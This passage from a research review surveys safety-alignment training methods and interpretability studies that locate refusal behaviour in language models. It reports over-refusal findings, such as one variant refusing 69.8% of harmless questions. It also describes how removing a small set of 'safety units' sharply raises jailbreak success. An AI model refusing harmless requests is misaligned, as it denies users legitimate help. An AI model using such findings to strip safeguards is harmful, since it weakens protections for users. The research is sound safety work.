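Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with labels for safety and helpfulness. For each prompt, the model generated several answers, a moderation model scored their safety, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. NSPO needs capability data to compute the projection but does not train the model on it.

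The results for Qwen include two earlier methods. W-DOOR trains the model towards safe answers and away from harmful ones, while BFPO combines preferences for safety and helpfulness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, and GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
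| Starting model | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

NSPO made Qwen about as safe as W-DOOR did, but without W-DOOR's large loss in mathematics. None of Qwen's seven capability scores fell by more than a tenth of a point. On Llama, NSPO cut the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest capability loss was about 3 points, on a test of following instructions.

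Less of this is due to the projection than the table suggests, because NSPO's model learned from its own answers and a recent moderation model's scores, while DPO and BFPO learned from a fixed set of answers. GRPO with the same rewards is a fairer comparison. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO made the models safe but considerably less capable. With the penalty, it preserved capability but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projection, did well on both safety and capability. It was also faster than GRPO with the penalty, taking 85 seconds per step on Llama compared with 108.

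Both starting models already refused most harmful requests, so they needed less correction than s1.1-32B, the reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60% of prompts. It isn't clear that the projection would allow the larger correction s1.1-32B would need.

Niu and colleagues do not report results on over-refusal, but there are two reasons to expect it. The reward measures only safety, so a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The projection also protects only what its examples cover. A question about killing a Python process probably produces activations similar to those of a harmful question, and having mathematics problems among the examples won't stop safety training from changing the answer. Adding such questions to the 1,000 examples might help, though it would leave fewer directions in which the model can learn to refuse.

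### Is NSPO really a whole-model method?

NSPO counts as whole-model training because it applies one rule throughout the network, but it computes a separate projection for each layer from that layer's inputs. If general tasks use nearly every direction in one layer and only a few in another, NSPO will almost freeze the first layer and let the second change freely.

NSPO selects what to train more finely than methods that freeze whole layers or attention heads, because it can protect some directions in a matrix and train the rest. Localised training would have to improve on NSPO in cases that this selection misses. For example, a head might use the same directions for general tasks and safety without the two conflicting. NSPO would block useful safety training there, but a method that measures gradient conflict would allow it.

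### Removing overlap with reference gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect existing abilities using gradients instead of activations. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), computes one reference gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that overlaps with these reference gradients.

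Take a network with three weights, a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0, 0) and a truthfulness gradient of (1, 2, 0):

1. Scale the first gradient to length 1, which gives u₁ = (1, 0, 0).
2. Subtract from the second gradient its overlap with u₁. This leaves (0, 2, 0), which scales to u₂ = (0, 1, 0).
3. Remove both directions from the safety gradient:

g_safe − (g_safe · u₁)u₁ − (g_safe · u₂)u₂

If g_safe is (3, −1, 2), this leaves (0, 0, 2). The second step makes the directions perpendicular, so removing one overlap can't bring back another. OGPSA recomputes u₁ and u₂ every K steps because the reference gradients change as the model trains. Sun, Zhang and colleagues set K to 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 5 for DPO.

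PCGrad would not have changed this safety gradient. Its dot products with the helpfulness and truthfulness gradients are both positive (3 and 1), so an ordinary safety step would improve all three objectives. OGPSA removes the overlap whether it helps or hurts, so here the safety loss falls by 4η instead of 14η, and helpfulness and truthfulness do not improve. OGPSA's advantage over PCGrad is that it needs gradients for the other abilities only occasionally.

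OGPSA also treats all the weights as one long list instead of working layer by layer. In the earlier example with two attention heads, the safety and utility gradients agreed in head A (+4) and conflicted in head B (−3), for a total of +1. OGPSA would bring the total to zero by changing these to about +3.6 and −3.6. The conflict in head B would get slightly worse, but the agreement in head A would cancel it out in the total. Cai and colleagues want to fix this weakness by looking at heads separately.

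### What OGPSA preserved

The safety data consisted of 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written by GPT-4o mini as the preferred answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and one followed by the other. They also tried mixing in 10,000 general examples. The results for Qwen after both stages were:

| Training | Resisting jailbreaks | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
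|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions without making the model easier to jailbreak, but the MMLU score fell further than with safety data alone. The recovery was only partial on Llama, where the instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with safety data alone and to 57.7 with OGPSA. Mixing in general data gave a slightly better score of 59.2 but left the model much easier to jailbreak than OGPSA did. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried only one amount of general data, and a smaller share might have preserved more safety.

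Their headline measure makes the improvement look broader than it was. It averages the percentage change from the starting model across ten tests. OGPSA raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained on Qwen and for more than the whole gain on Llama. The starting Qwen model answered 3.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the starting Llama model 1.9%, so a gain of a few points is a large percentage change.

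The choice of reference data affected how well OGPSA protected SimpleQA scores. With DPO on Qwen, the score was 1.6 without OGPSA, 1.9 with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.2 with only the truthfulness gradient. But the reference data doesn't always have to match the ability it protects. In a supervised fine-tuning run, 200 mathematics problems protected SimpleQA nearly as well as the usual reference data (3.4 compared with 3.6).

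Updating the gradients was more important. When the researchers computed them only once, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.5, no better than without OGPSA. This supports the earlier concern about methods that select the heads to train only once, at the start.

Comparing GPM with OGPSA bears more directly on whether to work layer by layer. GPM, an older method for learning tasks in sequence, chooses protected directions from each layer's activations, much as NSPO does. After supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, GPM and OGPSA scored similarly on resisting jailbreaks (86.7 and 87.4) and following instructions (61.9 and 63.0), but GPM scored lower on SimpleQA (1.1 against 3.6). Working layer by layer therefore isn't automatically better, although the two methods differ in other ways.

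None of these experiments tested over-refusal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used XSTest, but only its harmful prompts, and counted every refusal as a success. The harmless prompts would have been more revealing, because training on thousands of refusals could have taught the model to refuse those too.

### Balancing two sets of preferences

A developer who cares about helpfulness could train for it directly instead of only protecting what is already there. Chen and colleagues do this with RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives), which applies DPO to separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. It needs people to label which answers are more helpful, but no general capability data. Each training step goes as follows:

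1. Compute the gradient of each DPO loss, and add the gradients using the developer's weights w. Call the result g₀.
2. Use CAGrad to choose weights p for a correction that favours the objective that would improve least.
3. Lower any weight in p that exceeds the matching weight in w.
4. Scale the corrected mixture to a length of c‖g₀‖ and add it to g₀.

In a toy example, the developer gives two objectives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, but CAGrad computes weights of 0.69 and 0.31 for the correction. Step 3 changes these to 0.05 and 0.31, and the combined loss after one training step is 0.39 instead of 0.44. Ordinary training on the weighted loss gives 0.42. After 100 training steps, though, ordinary training has the lowest loss, at 0.20, compared with 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for CAGrad.

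Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO converges. If L₀ is the combined loss at the start, then at some point in the first T steps the squared length of its gradient is at most

2L₀ / (η(1 − c²)T)

This shrinks towards zero as T grows, so training approaches a point where the combined loss is flat. Such a point is Pareto critical, though it needn't be on the Pareto frontier. The proof assumes smooth losses, a small enough learning rate and gradients computed on the whole dataset. It doesn't cover the small batches used in practice.

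The guarantee is also no reason to prefer RACO to a weighted sum, because setting c to 0 removes the correction and makes the bound slightly tighter. The case for the correction therefore depends on the experiments.

In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained all the parameters of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on preference data that included BeaverTails prompts. They compared RACO with ordinary weighted DPO and AMoPO, another method for combining preferences. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%.

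The reported win rates all match whole or half wins out of 83 prompts. With that few prompts, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The larger wins are convincing, but several of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

Like CAGrad, RACO works with gradients for the whole network. The experiments didn't measure mathematics, coding or over-refusal, so they can show a better balance between the two kinds of preference, but not a smaller loss of capability.

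### Adding up separately trained changes

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoid having to balance gradients during training. They use DPO to train four copies of a model. One learns to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair and another the less helpful one, and the other two do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights of each opposing pair gives a preference vector:

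φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

The final model adds both vectors to the starting weights:

θ = θ_start + a·φ_helpful + b·φ_harmless

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0. It becomes 1.2 in the helpful copy and 0.9 in the unhelpful one, so its entry in φ_helpful is the difference, 0.3. If it becomes 0.9 in the harmless copy and 1.1 in the harmful one, its entry in φ_harmless is −0.2. With a and b both at 1, the final weight is 1.1. A developer who wants a more permissive model can lower b to 0.5, which gives 1.2, without more training. The two vectors still change this weight in opposite directions, so the conflict remains, but the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is much easier to adjust.

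The method needs helpfulness preference data but no general capability data. It uses no projection and applies a and b to every layer. In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2026) used similar vectors for several domains and found this to be 12 times faster than retraining.

Liang and colleagues tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral-7B, using preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. To check for over-refusal, it also judged whether the models refused 817 harmless factual questions. For the larger Llama model, the results were:

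| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.8 | 8.6 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1% |

Reward Soup averages the weights of separately trained models. Preference vectors scored about half a point lower on harmlessness than Reward Soup and Safe RLHF, but refused roughly half as many questions. Human raters also found the model's answers more helpful than those from Reward Soup, Safe RLHF or BFPO. BFPO refused fewer questions than preference vectors but was much less safe, so the results still show a trade-off. The refusal test was fairly easy, because most of its questions don't sound dangerous, but the Mistral model with preference vectors still refused 26.3% of the questions.

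Using opposing pairs seems to help, but perhaps partly because it changes the weights more. When Liang and colleagues used only the helpful and harmless copies, a preference model scored the larger Llama's harmlessness at 1.3, compared with 3.3 for the full method. The changes in opposing copies point in roughly opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other gives a vector almost twice as long as either, if the two changes are similar in size. A fair comparison would scale up the changes from the helpful and harmless copies to match.

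Adding more vectors brought back some of the conflict. In the smaller Llama model, adding vectors for honesty and psychological support lowered helpfulness, as scored by the preference models, from 1.4 to 1.0 and harmlessness from 3.6 to 2.7. Both scores stayed above the starting model's.

A version of the method that used PPO instead of DPO shows why refusal tests are necessary. On the larger Llama model, the preference models scored it as more helpful (2.5 compared with 2.0) and more harmless (5.9 compared with 3.3). But it also refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, up from 10.1%. Chen and colleagues used the same two preference models to plot RACO's trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO doesn't train against a reward model, so its training is less likely to exploit such scores, but a model with a high helpfulness score could still refuse many harmless questions.

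## Experiments that look for safety inside the network

NSPO and the other whole-model methods preserve much of a model's usefulness, and a developer can use them without knowing which layers or heads matter for safety. Training only selected parts could do better if safety and usefulness depend on different parts of the network, or conflict in only a few. To find out, researchers have examined the components of trained models. Some of their results suggest that refusal depends on a small part of the network, while others suggest that the weights involved in refusal also matter a lot for ordinary tasks.

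### What each kind of experiment can prove

The simplest experiment is to switch off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. If the model stops refusing harmful requests but still solves mathematics problems, refusal depends on that part more than mathematics does. Researchers can also copy activations from one model into another while both process the same text. If the second model's behaviour changes, the copied activations affect that behaviour.

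Swapping weights changes the network directly. Researchers replace some of the matrices in a model without safety training with the corresponding ones from a safety-trained model of the same architecture, and see which replacements cause refusals. Comparing subspaces is less direct. It measures whether two kinds of training moved the weights in similar directions, which reveals little about behaviour unless researchers also test the resulting models.

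These experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same part. Suppose a model refuses whenever the refusal signals from its layers add up to at least 2, and after safety training layers 10 and 20 each contribute 2. If researchers switch off layer 10, the model still refuses because layer 20 is enough, so layer 10 looks irrelevant. But if they copy layer 10's weights into a model that never refuses, that model starts refusing, so the layer looks sufficient. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether training layer 10 would have reduced helpfulness more than training layer 20.

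### Blocks of layers

The term "safety layers" comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a contiguous set of middle layers that carries an aligned model's ability to distinguish malicious requests. In Llama 3 8B, the published safety layers are layers 6 to 12 of 32. Freezing them during later fine-tuning largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed, at least when the new data consisted of ordinary instructions or contained a planted backdoor.

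One way to find such a block is to compare how much each layer changes on harmful and harmless prompts. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless worked solutions. The training made the models less safe. Afterward, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of a set of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

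For each layer, they divided the change in its activations on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones. A ratio of 1 means the activations changed equally on both, so the change probably has little to do with safety in particular. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7B model, it peaked in layers 15 to 19, where it was between 1.25 and 1.50.

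Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations. A probe that predicted whether a prompt was harmful was still about 98% accurate after the fine-tuning, but one that predicted whether the model would refuse became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, but the result suggests that a model can recognise harm without deciding to refuse.

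The pattern of lower safety with reasoning intact did not recur in either of two training runs on the 14B Qwen model, or in models from the Gemma and Ministral families, so it was not a general effect of reasoning data.

### Swapping weights between models

Activations show where a change appears, but an earlier layer may have caused it. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible. They used two pairs of models, each with one safety-trained model and one without that training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and a 7B DeepSeek model, and the other was two Llama 3.1 8B models. They copied selected matrices from the safety-trained model into the other model in its pair and counted how many harmful prompts the resulting model refused.

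They kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid that refuses half of them has therefore gained about half of the difference between the two models. The results on three sets of 30 harmful prompts were:

| Pair | Weights swapped | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All attention matrices | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | All MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 |
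| Llama | All attention matrices | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | All MLPs | 21 | 4 | 17 |

Zong and colleagues used a larger set of 100 prompts only with the DeepSeek pair. Swapping the MLPs produced 61 refusals, while swapping the attention matrices produced 8. They conclude that the MLPs carry most of the transferable refusal behaviour.

This is true of the MLPs as a whole, but in the DeepSeek model they contain about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so the MLPs of four layers are about the same size as the attention matrices of all 28. Zong and colleagues also swapped the MLPs four layers at a time, which allows a fairer comparison. Each block produced between 4 and 13 refusals on the 100 prompts, compared with 8 for all the attention matrices. Attention therefore transferred about as much refusal as a typical block of MLPs of similar size.

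The best block, layers 8 to 11, produced 13 refusals, but layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Zong and colleagues also built up hybrids by adding whichever block increased refusals most, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. That result is weaker evidence on SGXSTest, where no single block produced any refusals in the Llama pair and five blocks tied in the DeepSeek pair, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided which block came first.

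Swapping half of all the layers, both attention and MLPs, gave different results in the DeepSeek and Llama pairs. In the DeepSeek pair, the second half produced 44 refusals on the 100 prompts and the first half only 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half did much better on two of the three sets and the halves tied on the third. The evidence supports a mild concentration of safety in the middle MLPs, but the rest of the pattern differs between models.

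Different methods also point to different blocks:

| Model | Layers in total | Block | How researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | Published "safety layers" |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | Published "safety layers" |
| Phi-3 Mini | 32 | 11–15 | Published "safety layers" |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | Published "safety layers" |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 20–26 | Extra change on harmful prompts |
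| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15–19 | Extra change on harmful prompts |
| DeepSeek 7B | 28 | 8–11 | MLP weights that transferred most refusals |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8–11 | MLP weights that transferred most refusals |

The results for the Llama models agree well. But the blocks for the Qwen and DeepSeek 7B models don't overlap at all, even though the models share an architecture. These results may be compatible, because weights in layer 10 can cause a change that is most visible in layer 17. Still, a developer choosing which layers to train would get different answers depending on the method.

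### Correct and mistaken refusals

Zong and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek hybrids on 100 harmless prompts, chosen with a similar filter to find cases of over-refusal. Swapping all the MLPs produced 33 mistaken refusals, so the weights that transferred most of the correct refusals also transferred most of the mistaken ones. The filter makes this rate much higher than it would be on ordinary harmless prompts.

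The two kinds of refusal didn't transfer in a fixed proportion, though:

| Weights swapped | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |

The second half of the network produced almost three quarters as many correct refusals as all the MLPs, but only about a fifth as many mistaken ones. Adding more safety-trained weights could make a hybrid worse. On TwinPrompt, a hybrid with six of the seven MLP blocks gave 24 correct refusals and 9 mistaken ones, and adding the last block changed this to 19 and 11.

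This is encouraging for localised training because it suggests some parts have a better trade-off than others. But RealSafe's developers trained its weights together, and the swap only separated them afterwards. If they had trained the second half alone, its weights would have had to compensate for the untrained first half and might have turned out quite differently.

### Units for safety, usefulness or both

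The thousands of neurons in a layer may do different jobs, so Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, studied individual units (neurons in the MLPs and channels in the attention matrices). According to their hypothesis, a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, and safety training only teaches it to choose whether to fulfill or refuse a request and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple choice might need very few units.

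In one experiment, researchers scored every unit's importance on safety prompts and on ordinary tasks, based on how much its activations varied and how large its outgoing weights were. They sorted the units into four groups. Safety units mattered mainly on safety prompts, utility units mainly on ordinary tasks, and redundant units on neither. They classed the rest as shared.

To check the groups, Li and Kim removed one at a time from Llama 2 7B Chat. Here utility means average accuracy on six tests of general capability:

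| Group removed | Share of all units | Utility | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.3% | 10.0% |
| Safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 66.0% |
| Utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 28.3% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 14.6% |

The safety units are few, but removing them has a large and fairly specific effect on safety. In Llama 3 8B, removing a similar group, 1.4% of the units, raised the rate of successful attacks from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered utility by 3.6 points. This is the strongest evidence here that refusal depends on a small part of the network.

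The remaining 71% or so of Llama 2's units are shared, and Li and Kim use them to explain the alignment tax. They compared the chat model with the base model Meta started from, in which they classed 85.1% of the units as utility units and 14.9% as redundant. After alignment, units making up 67.9% of the network had moved from utility to shared, and 1.1% from utility to safety. Most of the redundant units remained redundant. On this account, alignment reduces capability because it reuses units that already contributed to utility instead of using the redundant ones.

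The explanation is plausible, but the labels may exaggerate the shift. Li and Kim had no shared or safety group for the base model, since it hadn't had safety training. Any unit that was important in both models and not specialised in the second would therefore be relabelled from utility to shared, even if its function had hardly changed. Meta's training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so safety wasn't the only possible cause of the changes.

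If reusing units causes the alignment tax, training only the redundant ones should avoid it. Li and Kim tried this with the original Llama 7B, updating the 20% of units they judged redundant. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 8.8%. However, full training improved general knowledge more, with an MMLU score of 37.8% compared with 33.7% for partial training.

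The training data consisted of general instructions rather than safety examples. Li and Kim expect the result to carry over because they regard safety training as a special case of alignment, but a refusal dataset could have different side effects. The selected units also received twice as many passes through the data, to bring the training loss down to a similar level. Training a random 20% of the units for the same number of passes would show whether the redundancy of the selected units matters.

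### Shared neurons in reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) separated the two objectives more cleanly. Using the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, they trained some reward models only on helpfulness comparisons, some only on harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. They trained six small base models on each of these three sets of comparisons, with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models.

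They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each model. Of the neurons selected in at least one of the helpfulness and harmlessness models, about half were selected in both. By chance, the figure would be about 30%. The chance level is this high because the selected neurons are mostly in the late layers, where two random selections would often overlap.

An overlap of one half on this measure means that two thirds of each list is shared, or about 6.7% of all neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5% of the total, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The overlap may come partly from pretraining. Both models started from the same network, so a neuron that was already very active on most text could end up on both lists without learning anything about either objective.

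In the models trained on both objectives, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The drops were 1.2 and 0.8 points for neurons only on the harmlessness list, and 0.0 and 0.8 points for those only on the helpfulness list. Part of this gap may be due to group size. Two thirds of each list is shared, so the shared group is twice as large as either of the others.

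Tanwar and Atanasova next tested whether the objectives use these neurons in compatible ways. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

| Neurons copied | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
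|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random | 0.375 | 0.088 |

On harmlessness tasks, the two sets of activations mostly pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, the score was close to zero, so the two sets agreed about as often as they disagreed. This is good evidence of conflict within shared neurons when a model judges risky requests, but much weaker evidence that the conflict affects ordinary tasks.

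The disagreement on risky requests is also unsurprising given what the single-objective models had learned, as their results on XSTest show:

| Trained on | Prefers to answer harmless prompts | Prefers to refuse harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The first two models, the specialists, had learned little more than to prefer answering or to prefer refusing. The mixed model scored lower than each specialist on the measure where that specialist did best, and Tanwar and Atanasova treat such losses as interference. But the mixed model was far better than either specialist at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The fact that the specialists push in opposite directions doesn't show that the mixed model had to sacrifice one goal for the other.

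In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the two specialists shrank as the models grew, consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that size helps. The mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. The largest of these 54 models is far smaller than a typical assistant, so the conflict may be milder in the models that developers release.

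### Testing directions instead of neurons

Training usually changes many neurons at once, and each combination of changes is a direction in weight space. Safety could have its own directions even if few neurons are used only for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

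The search for a safety subspace began with the alignment update, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition breaks this update into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much they contribute to it. The top k directions form the candidate safety subspace. If U has these directions as its columns, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects another update Δ onto the subspace, as in NSPO.

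The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems, and separately on harmful answers, and projected each of the new updates in this way. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain much of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one. They measured this with the energy ratio:

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

For a matrix, the squared length is the sum of its squared entries. If an update is (3, 4) and the subspace includes only the first direction, the projection is (3, 0) and the ratio is 9/25, or 36%.

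The ratios did not differ between harmful and useful updates, or from those for random subspaces of the same size. Keeping a larger share of the directions kept a proportionally larger share of each update. By this measure, neither kind of training favoured the alignment directions.

The projected updates did affect behaviour differently. Ponkshe and colleagues added each update to the aligned model, then measured its accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o mini score the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. In the smallest Qwen model, the full mathematical update raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. The part in the top quarter of the alignment directions raised it to 53%, and the part in a random quarter of directions raised it to 50%. The full harmful update raised the harm score from 1.55 to 2.09, while its alignment part raised the score to 1.80 and its random part to 1.65.

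The alignment directions therefore seemed to amplify whatever the model was learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning and that safety is very hard to separate from it.

Their results for the larger models fit this conclusion less well. The table shows how much of each update's full effect remained after keeping a quarter of the directions, calculated from the accuracies and harm scores they report:

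| Model | Mathematics, alignment directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harm, alignment directions | Harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the alignment directions roughly doubled both effects. In the three larger models, they still increased harmful learning considerably but made little consistent difference to mathematics. The mathematics figures for these three are rough because full training raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points, so a single point of accuracy changes the percentage by 9 to 14 percentage points. Even so, the results from the larger models are consistent with some directions mattering more to safety than to mathematics, though not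 with any mattering only to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the alignment directions from an update that mixed harmful examples with mathematics. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy, so they couldn't remove the harm and keep the mathematical skill. MMLU scores stayed level and the model refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the results. They repeated the projections one layer at a time in the 1.5B Qwen model, but couldn't separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers they tried.

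### Measuring the overlap between two kinds of training

Safety might still have its own directions outside the top of the alignment update. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared pairs of updates directly. For each update, they took the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of its energy. If the directions for one update are the columns of A and those for the other are the columns of B, the overlap is

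‖AᵀB‖² / min(a, b)

where a and b are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

The score means little without a comparison to chance. Suppose one update in a three-dimensional space uses the first and second directions, and the other uses the second and third. They share one of their two directions, so the overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/3, so this pair overlaps less than expected by chance.

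All the pairs of real updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The alignment and harmful updates were never the pair with the highest overlap in any layer of any model. They should have been if safety had its own subspace, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the main comparison, the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most.

Another possible explanation for this result is that similar training runs produce similar subspaces, whatever the data is about. The harmful and mathematical updates both came from short fine-tuning runs that started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by doing their own safety training on the base models. In that experiment, the mathematical and safety updates overlapped most, which is hard to explain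 if safety has its own subspace.

The overlap measure also ignores sign, so a step has an overlap of 1 with both an identical step and its exact opposite. High overlap shows that two kinds of training use the same directions, but not whether they conflict there. Detecting conflict requires a signed measure, such as the dot product of the gradients.

Zhu and colleagues used a signed measure, the cosine between two directions in the activations. One direction separates refusal from compliance, and the other separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The cosine was consistently negative from the early or middle layers onward, but its average size was only about 0.13. They interpret this as a sign that better reasoning reduces safety slightly but systematically. In the 7B model, the reasoning training moved activations away from refusal in all the layers they had singled out. In the 3B model,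 some layers moved towards refusal and others away, with an average close to zero, yet its safety fell almost as much. The opposing directions therefore can't fully explain the loss of safety.

### Can refusal be both localised and entangled?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears if refusing takes two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then deciding to decline. Recognition requires a good understanding of language, because a model has to know what a Python process is before it can tell that killing one is harmless. The decision could be much simpler. Li and Kim found a small group of units that refusals depend on and a much larger group that serves both safety and ordinary tasks, which fits this account. So does the finding that probes kept detecting harmful requests after the model had stopped refusing them.

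Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't rule out a small group of safety units either. They tested the largest directions in whole matrices, and changing 1% of the neurons might barely affect those directions. Their conclusion is also limited to linear subspaces. They accept that a single direction in a particular model's activations can strongly affect refusal, but they dispute that such a direction belongs only to safety and stays the same as the model continues to learn.

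NSPO's success is compatible with the deep entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found, even though NSPO made models much safer while barely changing their general capability. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the directions that ordinary alignment training happened to use, while NSPO restricts safety training to directions that general tasks rarely use. Alignment may be entangled with general learning because nothing in ordinary training keeps the two apart.

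The two-step picture also suggests a limit on localised training. Training only the small part that makes the decision may change how readily the model refuses without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That would move the model along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal without improving the trade-off. Improving it may require changing the shared parts, where the risk to general capability is greater. None of these experiments tests this directly.

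### From finding refusal to choosing what to train

Knowing exactly where refusal sits in a network wouldn't show which parts to train. The same problem arises in research on editing facts in language models. Researchers often confirm that they have located a fact by changing the weights there and checking that the model's answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger, whether that location is necessary, or whether it is the best one to edit. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the layer that appears to hold a fact is not the layer where editing works best.

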